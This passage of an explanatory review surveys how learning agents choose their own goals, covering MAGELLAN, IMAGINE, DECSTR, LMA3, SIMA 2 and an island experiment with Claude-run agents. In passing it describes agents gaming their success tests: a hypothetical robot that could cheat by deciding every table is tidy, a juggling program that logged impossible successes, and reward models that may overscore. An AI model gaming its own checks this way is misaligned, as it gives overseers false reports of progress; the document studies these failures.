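MAGELLAN instead trains a language model to predict the agent's success from the wording of the goal. Gaven and colleagues tested it in Little-Zoo, a text world where each goal pairs an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a list of the objects present. To grow a lion, the agent has to water a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore, and feed the grown herbivore to the baby lion, which takes at least ten actions. If the scene has no water, the goal is impossible. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore.

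The agent is a small language model with 248 million parameters that learns by reinforcement to choose actions. A separately trained version of the same model reads the goal and the scene and outputs the probability that the agent will succeed. It learns from the outcomes of the last 5,000 episodes. The program also keeps earlier copies of this predictor, and measures progress on a goal $g$ as the difference between the newest copy's prediction and the oldest copy's:

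$$|LP(g)| \approx |C_{\text{new}}(g) - C_{\text{old}}(g)|$$

The predictor can estimate the chance of success even for a goal the agent has never tried. Failing to grow a coyote in a scene without water can lower the predicted chance of growing a lion in a scene without water. After training, the predictor's internal representations grouped many of the impossible goals by which object was missing, although nobody had labelled them that way.

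Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groupings to reach 90% success on every type of possible goal. The method with separate records never mastered the task of growing carnivores. A method that used expert groupings learned faster than MAGELLAN, largely because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, which the method could easily avoid.

On goals held back from training, MAGELLAN's predictions of the agent's success were off by 0.11 on average. The average error was 0.09 with expert groupings and 0.53 with separate records, which start every new goal at zero success. But for growing carnivores, MAGELLAN's error was 0.30, mostly because it overestimated how well the agent would do.

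The language model's prior knowledge was not enough to produce these results. When the researchers froze the predictor's language model and trained only a small network on top of it, the agent got no further than growing plants. A likely reason is that goals with similar wording can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, "grow lion" with water present and "grow lion" without it are nearly the same text, but only one is possible.

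MAGELLAN also depends on random choices to find the first success of each type, since a goal the agent has never reached shows no progress. In the full set of about 20 million goals, 92% were impossible, and random exploration was too slow to find learnable ones within the available computing time. The researchers therefore used a smaller set with a lower share of impossible goals. Little-Zoo is deterministic, so these experiments don't show how well the method would handle goals with random outcomes, like the coin flip.

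### Keeping harder goals within reach

Even a perfect estimate of progress does little to help an agent choose a goal if it isn't making progress on any of them. The harder goals in a game such as Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, build on easier ones. To make a stone pickaxe, an agent first has to collect wood, place a table, make a wooden pickaxe and mine stone. If it has to rediscover this sequence one movement at a time, it will almost never succeed, so it will see no progress that would lead it to choose the goal.

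*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) turns each goal the agent has mastered into a single step. The agent has two policies. The upper policy is a language model with 7 billion parameters that reads a description of the scene and picks a subgoal. The lower policy is a network with about 2 million parameters that takes an image of the scene as input and carries out the subgoal with basic actions, such as moving left.

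At first the language model can call only basic actions, so it might work towards "collect wood" through a series of moves followed by a chop. When this succeeds, the program stores the series as an example of "collect wood" and trains the lower policy on it. Another model estimates whether the lower policy can reach the goal from the current scene. Once that looks likely, the language model can call "collect wood" as a subgoal, so placing a table takes a few decisions instead of dozens.

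Carta and colleagues used a version of MAGELLAN to select goals for every agent in their comparison, so the results measure the benefit of compiling skills rather than that of the selection rule. After 250,000 steps, HERAKLES scored 39.1 on a measure that gives extra weight to success on rare and difficult goals. The same language model restricted to basic actions scored 23.6, and two other agents with upper and lower policies scored 27.6 and 7.8.

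The size of this advantage is uncertain. Each figure is an average of five runs, and HERAKLES scored only 15 after the same number of steps in a separate test in the same paper. The agent that scored 27.6 normally starts with skills learned from demonstrations, but it didn't have them in this comparison. HERAKLES also needed 200 hours on four high-end graphics processors, compared with 60 hours for the language model alone.

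### What stays with the designer

Goal selection is the only one of the five parts of goal-setting that these rules move fully into the agent. The standard of preference still depends on both the designers' formula and the agent's own record, as it did for the household robot. The designers also set how long that record is and what share of choices are random.

In all four systems, the designers define the goal space and the goal-achievement function. In ScienceWorld, for instance, a goal counts as reached when its exact words appear in the description of the room. The goal generator is also mostly external to the agent. CURIOUS draws its own target positions, but from ranges that its developers set. MAGELLAN and HERAKLES select from existing goals, and the ScienceWorld agent selects from goals that a social partner, in this case a program, has pointed out in its past episodes.

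The ScienceWorld experiments give some idea of how much these outside parts matter. In one, Teodorescu and colleagues let the social partner name everything the agent had achieved, not just outcomes related to freezing and boiling water. The agent collected around 50,000 goals, many about containers inside other containers, and the useful memories were lost among the rest. It scored zero on the 14 goals the researchers cared about, although they stopped these runs halfway through the usual training. Removing the limit on which goals counted lowered the score by about 70 points, whereas choosing goals of intermediate difficulty had raised it by about 10.

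## Can an agent use language to invent goals that nobody gave it?

An agent can only select a goal that something has already generated. Earlier generators often learned from situations the agent had been in, so they proposed goals much like what it had already done. Language makes it easier to propose goals that are less familiar. Anyone who knows the phrases "grasp the tree" and "grow the lion" can put together "grow the tree", even if they have never seen a tree grow. Colas and colleagues' IMAGINE was the first clear test of whether a learning agent could also combine phrases into new goals and benefit from doing so.

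### Playground and the social partner

IMAGINE acts in Playground, a simulated two-dimensional space. Each scene contains three objects from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, and two supplies, food and water. Every object is red, blue or green and has a random size and position. The agent controls a hand that can move, grasp and release. An animal grows if the agent brings it food or water, a plant grows only with water, and furniture never grows. The agent receives each object's type, colour, size and position as a list of numbers rather than as an image. The list does not indicate that a cactus and a rose, for example, are both plants.

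A small grammar produces 256 achievable goals, which all begin with "go", "grasp" or "grow". Examples are "go bottom left", "grasp any blue thing" and "grow green animal".

The agent shares this world with a social partner, a program that plays the part of a parent. When the agent announces its goal at the start of an episode, the partner places the objects the goal requires in the scene, along with some random ones. When the episode ends, the partner describes what the agent has done, for example "you grasp red door". It never gives the agent instructions or rewards. Colas and colleagues chose descriptions because parents rarely teach language by giving commands and rewarding obedience.

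At first the agent knows no sentences, so it feeds its policy random numbers in place of a goal. As it receives descriptions from its partner, it removes the word "you" from each and adds the rest to its list of known goals. The partner never mentions 64 of the 256 goals, even when the agent achieves one of them. The researchers used these 64 to test what the agent could do beyond the goals it had heard.

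### A learned test and a rule for swapping words

To practise the goals it invents, IMAGINE needs a test of success that also works for new sentences, so it learns a goal-achievement function from the partner's descriptions. Each sentence the partner uses to describe a final scene becomes an example of success for that scene, and each known sentence the partner leaves out becomes an example of failure. The function checks each object separately and outputs yes if any of them satisfies the sentence. For "grow" sentences, it learns to use the change in an object's size since the start of the episode.

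Because it learns what individual words refer to, the function can often recognize when a goal has been achieved even if the partner has never used the sentence describing it, though far from perfectly. In a separate test, it scored 0.98 on familiar goals and 0.64 on held-out ones, on a scale where 1 means no missed successes and no false alarms.

The goal generator is a simple rule. It looks for two known sentences that differ by a single word, such as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", and then treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". If the result is not already a known goal, it goes on a separate list of imagined goals. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a goal from either list with equal probability, and it does not use learning progress to choose which goal to take from the list.

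IMAGINE thus has the same parts of goal-setting inside it as the fourth version of the household robot.

### What imagination added

Colas and colleagues trained ten agents that imagined goals and ten that did not. All of them received the partner's descriptions, and they succeeded about 95% of the time on the goals it described. On the held-out goals, the agents with imagination succeeded 76% of the time and those without it 51%. The standard deviation was 10 percentage points in both groups, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

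The gain depended on the structure of the policy network. IMAGINE's policy applies the same small network to each object separately and adds up the results, so whatever it learns about handling a lion is available for handling a tree. Agents with a flat network, which takes in the whole scene at once, succeeded on 15% of held-out goals with imagination and 17% without, a difference well within chance. Even on the goals that the partner described, they succeeded only about 40% of the time, although they learned from the same kind of goal-achievement function. An agent has to transfer skills between objects fairly well before practising invented goals can help it.

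Growing plants is the clearest example of how the agents benefited. The partner described animals growing but never plants. In tests before imagination began, the agents brought plants food and water about equally often, a reasonable guess given what they had learned about animals. Once they could imagine goals such as "grow green tree", they began to practise them. The goal-achievement function rewarded them only when the plant got bigger, which food never caused, so they gradually brought more water and less food. Nobody had told them that food was the wrong choice or suggested growing a tree as a goal.

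The discovery that plants need water probably accounts for most of the rise to 76%, because it applies to dozens of the 64 held-out goals. Of these goals, 44 concern growing plants or living things in general. Another 12 combine familiar words in unfamiliar ways, such as "grasp red tree", and agents did very well on these without imagination. The last eight contain the word "flower", which the partner never uses, and the agents failed at them. An agent that achieved all 12 recombined goals, half of the 44 and none of the eight would score 53%, close to the 51% that agents without imagination scored. Most of the room for improvement was therefore in growing plants.

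### Which imagined goals help

Colas and colleagues tested whether any extra goals would have helped by making the agent's training more varied. They changed which goals the agent imagined while keeping the rate at which it imagined them the same. The rule can produce 136 new sentences, of which 56 are achievable, and all 56 are among the held-out goals.

| Imagined goals | Held-out goals included | Achievable share | Better than no imagination? |
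|---|---|---|---|
| Word-swapping rule | 56 of 64 | 41% | Yes |
| Half of the rule's sentences | about 28 of 64 | about 41% | Yes |
| Rule, with twice as many useless sentences | 56 of 64 | about 26% | No significant difference |
| Exactly the held-out goals | 64 of 64 | 100% | Yes |
| Random strings of known words | almost none | almost none | No significant difference |

Random sentences did not help agents achieve the held-out goals, so variety alone cannot explain the gain. The ordinary rule did about as well as a perfect list. When the agent imagined only half of the sentences, it improved as much on the plant goals it had not imagined as on those it had, presumably because practice with one plant carries over to others.

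Adding useless sentences was more harmful than removing useful ones. When about a quarter of its imagined goals were achievable, the agent no longer did significantly better than one without imagination. This matters for scaling up because a larger vocabulary can be combined into nonsense in many more ways. Some of the unachievable goals the rule produces are ungrammatical, such as "grasp red blue thing", and others, such as "grow red lamp", are reasonable to try in an unfamiliar world.

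Agents that imagined impossible goals brought food and water to furniture more often, which Colas and colleagues welcomed and compared to a child trying to feed a doll. Agents with the perfect list did not explore more in this way. Whether this behavior counts as creativity or wasted effort depends on whether the agent could have learned something from it, and in Playground the agent could not.

Learning progress can steer an agent away from impossible goals, as MAGELLAN did in Little-Zoo, which Gaven and colleagues built on top of Playground. But neither MAGELLAN nor HERAKLES invents goals, and Carta and colleagues say they leave this to another mechanism.

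### How much the partner contributed

In the main experiment, the partner watched every episode and described everything relevant. Few parents could keep this up, so the researchers also tried partners that spoke less, running each setup five times.

When the partner was present in a random 10% of episodes, agents with imagination did about as well as agents without it whose partner was always present. When the partner was present only for the first 10% of episodes, agents with imagination did significantly better than that comparison group. They had learned enough from the early descriptions to continue without the partner. Agents with imagination also did about as well as the comparison group when their partner gave only one positive and one negative description at a time, whether in every episode or in half of them.

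These results concern the partner's descriptions, but the partner also arranged the scene. If the agent decided to grow a tree, the partner put a tree and some water in front of it. The agent had to find out what to do with the water, but it never had to search for a tree, or notice that there wasn't one and choose another goal. An agent in an ordinary kitchen would often imagine goals that were possible in general but not there and then.

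The agent's vocabulary also came entirely from the partner. The rule only rearranges words the agent has heard, so the agent never imagined a goal about a flower, although flowers appeared in its scenes and it could pick them up. Its sentences follow a few patterns with three verbs, and it changed at most one word of a sentence it had heard. Within those limits, the agent came up with the goal "grow green tree" itself, and practising that goal taught it something nobody had described.

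### Learning goals before learning words

IMAGINE cannot pursue any meaningful goal until someone speaks to it. Infants, however, reach for things and stack them long before they understand sentences. In *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020) designed DECSTR, the block-moving agent mentioned earlier, to learn physical skills before language, as infants do.

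DECSTR controls a simulated robot arm that can move three coloured blocks. Its designers programmed it to describe the scene by recording, for each pair of blocks, whether the two are close together and whether either is above the other. That makes nine yes-or-no facts, so a goal is a list of nine ones and zeros. There are 512 such lists, but only 35 describe physically possible arrangements, including towers and pyramids. The agent doesn't know in advance which 35.

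The first phase uses no language. DECSTR moves blocks around and adds each new arrangement it ends up with to the goals it can select. It favours goals on which its success rate is changing and still low, and it rewards itself when the nine facts match its goal. It eventually mastered all 35 arrangements. After an initial period, a simulated partner helped it explore by starting 30% of episodes with blocks already stacked and often placing a block in the gripper. Agents without this help did significantly worse.

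Language comes in the second phase. The partner watches the trained agent and describes one change in each episode, using one of 102 sentences such as "put red above green". DECSTR uses 5,000 of these descriptions to train a goal generator that takes a sentence and the current arrangement and proposes arrangements that would satisfy the sentence. Training the generator took a few minutes on a single processor, whereas the first phase took about three days on 24.

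On average, about 17 arrangements were compatible with a given starting point and sentence, and the training examples included only about a fifth of them. The generator still found at least 90% of the compatible arrangements, and at least 93% of its proposals were correct. It did about as well with sentences it had not seen in training.

To follow an instruction, the agent uses the policy from the first phase to pursue one of these arrangements, and switches to another if that fails. Akakzia and colleagues compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm but took each sentence directly as its goal.

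| Test | DECSTR | Sentences directly as goals |
|---|---|---|
| Single instruction, first attempt | 89% | 76% |
| Single instruction, within five attempts | 99% | 76% |
| Instructions combined with "and", "or" and "not", first attempt | 74% | not possible |
| The same, within five attempts | 94% | not possible |
| Random instructions completed in a row | 14.9 | 3.0 |

DECSTR can handle combined instructions because each sentence corresponds to a set of goal arrangements. For "put red above green and blue close to red", it keeps only the arrangements that appear in both sets. The direct agent never learned to stack, so extra attempts did not help it. This comparison may overstate the value of learning goals first. The paper reports that the direct agent trained for 14,000 episodes, while DECSTR needed about 1.2 million to reach 95% success on its spatial goals. If the first figure is correct,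 the direct agent may have failed at stacking because it had too little practice.

DECSTR can use the same policy to follow instructions or to pursue goals it selects for itself, but its own goals are less inventive than IMAGINE's. IMAGINE can aim at something it has never seen happen, whereas DECSTR, apart from a random first goal, selects only arrangements it has already experienced during the first phase. DECSTR also cannot represent anything its nine facts leave out, such as lining the blocks up along the edge of the table. Unlike IMAGINE, however, it does not need another speaker to get started.

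### Can borrowed words become the agent's own?

One could argue that if every word in an agent's goals came from someone else, the goals did too. The IMAGINE paper responds with an argument from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children acquire much of their ability to direct themselves from other people. For example, a parent says "now find the blue one", the child later says it aloud while playing alone, and eventually the child only thinks it. *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a review of research on children's inner speech, describes words that once regulated others as being "turned back on the self".

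Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, apply this to machines. They argue that an agent that needs someone else's sentences to act is not autonomous, but becomes so by learning to produce such sentences itself. In their example, IMAGINE, a goal-achievement function takes over the partner's job of recognising what has happened, and a generator produces new sentences of the kind the partner might have used. They accept that the agent also picks up the partner's outlook. If the partner talks only about objects and their colours, the agent will imagine goals about those. On their view, this is no objection, since people also form their ambitions in a language and culture they did not choose. *Position* (2026) extends the idea to current language models, arguing that social dialogue has to be internalised before it can become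 reasoning.

Research on children supports part of Vygotsky's account. *Private speech* (Liang, Tay and Dennis, 2026) reports strong evidence that children's self-talk becomes quieter and more internal as they grow, but little evidence that this happens at fixed ages. The experiment in which the partner left early also fits the account, because the agents kept inventing and practising goals after the last description.

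The main reason for doubt is that IMAGINE may not internalise anything in Vygotsky's sense. The review *Inner Speech* explains that Vygotsky believed speech changes profoundly as it moves inward, so he rejected the psychologist John B. Watson's view that inner speech is ordinary speech that has gradually become too quiet to hear. IMAGINE's sentences hardly change, because the agent only deletes "you" and sometimes swaps a word.

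An agent can also talk like a child without inventing its own goals. Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o, a language model, that it was a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with building blocks, and sorted its 509 remarks into types. The mix of types correlated strongly with that of children in one study (0.93) but not with that of children in another (0.01). Even where the match was close, the model was playing a role assigned by its prompt and had no parent whose guidance it could have internalized.

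In 2021, Sigaud and colleagues, including two of IMAGINE's creators, described IMAGINE and DECSTR as Vygotskian agents, but their checklist of abilities marked internalisation as absent from both. They credited it only to GANGSTR, which remembers goals that its tutor has proposed and practises them alone. They also judged language in IMAGINE and DECSTR to be "more indexical than symbolic", meaning that each word refers to something in the agent's experience but the words do not help to define one another. A child who learns the word "flower" can ask what flowers need, hear that they are plants, and decide to water one. IMAGINE cannot ask questions, and it could not use the sentence "a flower is a plant" if its partner said it.

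## If a language model proposes the goals, has the agent set them?

IMAGINE's word-swapping rule was as likely to produce "grow red lamp" as "grow green tree", because the rule didn't distinguish lamps from trees. A language model trained on a large body of text can rate the second goal as more plausible before the agent has tried either. Since 2023, researchers have used such models in place of hand-written goal generators. The language model proposes goals, judges whether the agent has reached them, or does both, while a separate policy learns to act.

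Some systems ask a language model for new and interesting problems to solve. An early example was OMNI (2023), short for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness". The reasoning, according to *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, is that language models have picked up from human data a sense of what people find interesting. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes how Voyager (2023) explored Minecraft by prompting a language model for a curriculum and stored the programs that worked as reusable skills.

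### LMA3

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* went further with an agent called LMA3, in which ChatGPT proposes the goals, describes what the agent has done and decides what counts as success. The agent acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. At each of 25 steps it picks one of the 30 to 50 commands possible at that point, such as opening the fridge or slicing a potato. The game gives it no goals and no score. A typical episode goes like this:

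1. The goal generator, a prompt to ChatGPT, contains the record of the previous episode and up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached. ChatGPT replies with a harder goal and a plan made of two to four goals from the list. To serve a fried potato and a roasted apple on a dining chair, for example, the agent should fry the potato, cook the apple, and put both on the chair.
2. The agent plays back the commands that achieved each of these subgoals before. It then tries random commands, favouring those it has rarely used.
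3. The relabeller, a second prompt, asks ChatGPT to list up to ten things the agent achieved and when it achieved them. This is hindsight relabelling without a hand-written describer.
4. The reward function, a third prompt, asks whether the agent reached the main goal, the subgoals and each goal on the relabeller's list.
5. For every goal that the relabeller described, the agent stores the shortest series of commands that has achieved it.

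For the first 4,000 episodes, the goal generator stays off and the agent draws its goals at random from those the relabeller has already described.

After 10,000 episodes, LMA3 had collected about 9,000 differently worded goals, including "cook two red ingredients" and "waste food". Many were probably duplicates, since "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two. As a stricter test, the researchers wrote 69 goals and did not show them to the agent. They searched its memory with a perfect checker and found series of commands that achieved 98% of the 69 goals, averaged over five runs. An agent trained on those 69 goals with perfect feedback reached 100%. The 98% includes things LMA3 had done without recognising them as goals, so its success rate when asked to achieve these goals was lower.

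The goal generator, which was meant to invent the agent's goals, contributed surprisingly little. Without the researchers' extra tips, agents scored 99% with it and 98% when they drew only from goals the relabeller had described. It made the agent's goals slightly more diverse, but nearly all its proposals were recipes. The tips had a larger and more lasting effect on what the agent pursued. They were 11 example goals that the researchers wrote into the relabeller's prompt, such as "use the oven for the second time", in place of 11 simpler ones.

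ChatGPT was also an imperfect judge, missing 9% of the real successes and accepting 9% of the failures in 100 episodes that people had labelled. LMA3's policy is little more than a list of memorised commands, which works only because the kitchen is identical at the start of every episode. The researchers chose this simple learner to save money, since each run already cost about $240 in calls to ChatGPT. They estimated that a neural network able to handle varied kitchens would need about a million episodes, at more than $22,000 per run.

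### Goals written as code

A language model can also write the test of success once, as a program, instead of judging every episode. Pourcel et al. (2024), in *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*, used a language model to generate goals as code for reward functions. For the household robot, the goal "put the cup in the sink" might become a function that returns 1 if the cup's coordinates lie inside the sink and 0 otherwise. The function takes very little compute to run and always returns the same result for the same outcome. But it can only test facts that the simulator makes available, and the agent will learn any mistake in it, such as counting a cup that the robot is holding above the sink.

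This design also separates generating goals from selecting them. The language model writes goals using estimates of how difficult and learnable they are, and the agent practises the ones it is making progress on. Pourcel et al. found, in experiments they describe as preliminary, that their method generated a higher proportion of learnable goals than an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC, a successor to OMNI.

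### SIMA 2's task setter and reward model

Commercial video games rarely expose the coordinates that such a program would need. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, therefore uses one language model to set tasks and another to judge videos of the attempts.

SIMA 2's policy is itself a language model, a small version of Google's Gemini that the developers trained further to play games. It receives images of the screen and an instruction, and outputs key presses, mouse movements and text. It needed the extra training because unmodified Gemini models play badly. In SIMA 2's training environments, the small model completed 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

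Most of the training data came from people playing games. In one arrangement described in *SIMA 2*, a person called the Setter watched the screen and gave live instructions to another person, the Solver, who controlled the character. In the self-improvement experiments, a Gemini model takes the Setter's role and is prompted to give instructions that the agent can probably carry out from the current state of the game.

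After each attempt, the reward model scores the video from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. The developers adjusted the rubric until the scores matched people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small sample. The agent trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

### What self-improvement achieved

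The developers first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never seen in training. They started with a fixed set of tasks that people supplied, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop hut's menu. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on every task and had a higher average score than people who had played ASKA for hours.

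People chose the tasks in this experiment, so it shows that the agent could improve through practice but not that the system could find useful goals. The reward model that guided the training also scored the results, so some of the improvement could reflect behaviour that it scores too highly.

The second experiment did use the task setter. The researchers prompted it to favour skills that help a player advance, including gathering resources, crafting, using menus and building. They also gave it the agent's scores so that it could concentrate on the agent's weakest skills. ASKA's crafting menu, for instance, was quite unlike those in the training games, and the agent learned to use it only after the task setter focused on it.

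To measure the result, the researchers instructed the trained agent by hand as it worked through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of things a player has to gather and build. It built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the original SIMA 2. This is better evidence of real improvement than the scores on the fixed tasks, because whether the agent built a shelter does not depend on the reward model's score. But the comparison was with agents that had not practised in ASKA at all. An agent that had practised for as long on tasks chosen by people, or at random, might have done just as well.

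The developers also tested whether the improvement carried over to new surroundings, using Genie 3, a model that generates three-dimensional worlds in real time from text or an image. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and its scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. The test tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom, took place in natural landscapes where it had not practised, and it improved on most of them too. Most of these tasks involved finding the way to something, and the reward model again supplied the scores.

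### When the judge is wrong

A similar method failed badly in *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents could improve without human help in old handheld games such as Pokémon and Zelda. A single model, Gemma-4-31B, looked at the screen, proposed tasks, attempted them and judged the results. If it judged that it had succeeded, it practised the task again from a slightly altered starting point. The researchers then trained it to imitate the attempts it had judged successful.

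The agent's success rate on the benchmark's 500 test tasks fell from 40.7% to 22.6%. In Pokémon Red, where it had practised, it fell from 38.8% to 8.2%. The declines were larger still in the games reserved for testing. Ashok and colleagues suspect that the model could not accurately judge whether it had completed a task, in which case it would have been learning to imitate failures. They could detect the decline because they checked the test tasks with programs that compared screen images instead of relying on the model's judgement.

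Ashok and colleagues tested one implementation with one model, so their result doesn't show that self-generated tasks are bound to fail. It does show how much the approach depends on the model that judges success. SIMA 2's reward model was separate from its policy, and its developers had calibrated it against human preferences. In GameBoyWorlds, the model had to rely on its own understanding of unfamiliar games both to act and to judge its actions.

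### Choosing goals worth practising

Even if the judge is accurate, a language model could propose goals that teach the agent little. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans'* tested part of the assumption behind OMNI by comparing the choices of five language models with those of 175 people.

People and language models played the same alchemy game. On each turn, players chose one of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. After 144 turns, they faced a surprise test on all six potions, for which people received no extra reward. People brewed their chosen potion 40% of the time and scored 64% on the test, because they had gradually learned many of the recipes. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people when choosing their own goals, but did much worse on the test. They had often gone back to potions they already knew how to make.

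Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main exception, learned nearly all the recipes and chose easy potions about as often as people did, although its runs varied less than people's did. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* reports that telling models to act as human participants changed little.

These results don't apply directly to a task setter, because the models in the alchemy game chose goals for themselves, whereas SIMA 2's setter chooses them for another model and has instructions to build up particular skills. But they suggest that a language model left to its own preferences may keep choosing what already works, when a learner needs to practise things it can't yet do. Pourcel et al. avoid relying on those preferences by using the agent's measured progress to select which of the proposed goals it practises.

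### Two ways to count the parts

The five-part test gives different answers depending on whether the language model counts as part of the agent:

| | SIMA 2's policy alone | SIMA 2's policy, task setter and reward model | LMA3, including ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal space | outside | partly inside | partly inside |
| Goal generator | outside | inside | inside |
| Goal selection | outside | inside | inside |
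| Goal-achievement function | outside | inside, calibrated to people's preferences | inside |
| Standard of preference | outside | researchers' prompt, agent's scores | researchers' prompts and examples |

In the terms of *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), SIMA 2's policy is "extrinsic" because its goals come from outside it, while the combined system is autotelic.

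On one reading, then, the combined system sets its own goals. It can run for days without anyone supplying a task, and its scores influence what it practises next. Splitting the work between several components doesn't rule this out, because IMAGINE also does so. By the convention that an agent includes everything that runs without further input from people, the task setter is part of the agent.

On the other reading, the policy is still following instructions, which a language model now writes instead of a person. DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* uses the phrase "self-directed play", but also explains that the cycle begins with Gemini providing a task and an estimated reward. The policy itself neither chooses the task nor judges the result.

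Automating the instructor doesn't by itself make the learner autonomous. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (November 2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues used a language model to build games and tasks that exercise chosen skills. Programs with access to the games' hidden state then produced instructions and expert demonstrations, and a model with 4 billion parameters learned by imitating 150.3 hours of this play. Although no person demonstrated anything, the trained model is still an instruction follower. It did not choose what it practised, and its successes and failures did not affect the lessons.

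It is harder to describe the language model as an instructor when there is no separate learner and one agent both plans the practice and does it. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a language model agent that keeps a record of its skills and uses it to plan further practice. A formula scores each candidate task on four dimensions, two of which depend on how many skills the agent has in a category and how often it has used them. The agent carries out the chosen tasks in a restricted folder and updates its record. Although the agent plans its own practice, its designers wrote the scoring formula.

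### Telling an agent from its instructor

One useful experiment would give the task setter another agent's scores. If it kept proposing the same tasks, it would be working through a fixed syllabus. It would pass if its proposals changed to suit the other agent, because the goals would then depend on the learner's own history, as they did for the third household robot. SIMA 2's setter would probably pass, since it focused on crafting when the agent was bad at crafting. But a good human tutor would pass too, so this experiment can only rule out the weakest kind of goal-setting.

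Even if the language model is trained to propose goals suited to the agent, the agent has not set them. *Codeplay* uses reinforcement learning to train a language model, the Setter, to write programming puzzles that are new and suitably difficult for a second agent, the Solver. In early experiments, changing the Setter's reward shifted the balance between difficulty and novelty. This training ties the two models more closely together than prompting does, but a teacher can also learn from pupils without the pupils setting their own work.

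A more revealing experiment would remove the goal setter after training and leave the policy in the game without instructions. IMAGINE kept inventing goals after its partner had left. If SIMA 2's policy likewise began to choose tasks and pursue them, it would have learned to set goals, but if it stood still, it would have remained an instruction follower. Both ASKA experiments gave the policy instructions, so they don't show which it would do. Its training makes standing still more likely. *SIMA 2* explains that the developers included examples of doing nothing so that the agent would stay still after finishing a task.

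In SIMA 2, the setter works during self-improvement, and a user takes its place afterwards. Because the setter does not always accompany the policy, a defender of the combined reading could not fairly object that removing the setter removes part of the agent. The training system chose many of the training goals itself, within limits that the researchers set in a prompt, and produced an agent that is better at following goals from other people.

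## What do instruction-following language models do when they are given no task?

Since 2025, researchers have connected general-purpose language models to tools or a simulated world and given them no task, to see what they do.

These agents resemble goal-conditioned policies, with the prompt as the goal. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy of a language model agent as $\pi(a_t \mid H_t, g)$, where $g$ is a goal in words and $H_t$ is the history of the agent's observations and actions. Developers train the models to act on such prompts by rewarding them for giving answers that people prefer and for completing tasks. But most language models have no separate goal encoding, because the instruction is part of the same text as everything else they read. Usually, no goal-achievement function scores them after training either.

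A goal-conditioned policy needs a goal as input before it can run, but a language model can continue from any text. A language model agent with no task therefore still has a prompt, and the prompt's wording may encourage some kinds of activity over others.

### Thirty hours on an island

For *Is this machine playing?*, MIT researchers used Claude Code, a coding assistant that lets a language model run commands on a computer, to control a body on a simulated island. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and the researchers named the resulting agent Eko. The island has platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko reads a text listing of every object's position and shape. It can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things, and none of these actions is scored.

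Thirteen copies of Eko each spent 30 hours there, all starting from the same state. A program opened each session with the word "Begin". Every hour, the program cleared the model's context (the text available to it) and restored the island. Only Eko's files carried over, mainly a diary and notes on what it had learned. Whenever the model ended its turn, the program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

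The thirteen histories differed widely. Eight agents climbed the Spire, one of them in its second hour and another only in its last. Agent 12 never stepped onto a platform and spent most of its time laying out figures on the ground, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes and rolled the rock at ten other cubes arranged like bowling pins. After it accidentally threw the ring into the sea, it built a heart as a memorial. Some agents also rested, answering the automatic message with a single full stop.

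Agent 10 even changed its own test of success. It had taught itself to juggle two blocks, and a program it wrote reported 50 successful rounds in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that this was impossible, since a block took about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The program had been grabbing each block again just after releasing it. The agent cancelled the false record, although nobody would have objected to it, and tried again under stricter rules. This made its test harder to pass, whereas the household robot in its fifth version could have cheated by deciding that every table was tidy.

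The researchers argue that this behaviour meets four classical criteria of play: the agents made up unnecessary rules, returned to activities in new forms, pretended objects were something else, and treated their goals lightly. They take no position on whether Eko enjoys anything. Agents running two smaller Claude models also met the criteria, but Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smallest, Haiku 4.5. Another Claude model assigned these scores, so they are less independent than ratings by people would be.

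Eko generates its goals, selects among them and decides whether it has reached them, which are three of the five parts of goal-setting. Unlike IMAGINE, it doesn't need a hand-written rule to invent a goal or a partner to describe what it has done. The source of its standard of preference is less clear, and could be the model's training, the prompt or both.

### Did the agents learn anything?

The researchers then gave the experienced agents four goals and an hour in a fresh copy of the island to pursue each one. They compared these agents with 13 otherwise identical agents whose diary and notes were still blank. Both groups used the same model weights, so any advantage had to come from what the experienced agents had written down.

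| Goal | Agents with 30 hours of experience | Agents with none |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | No clear advantage | No clear advantage |

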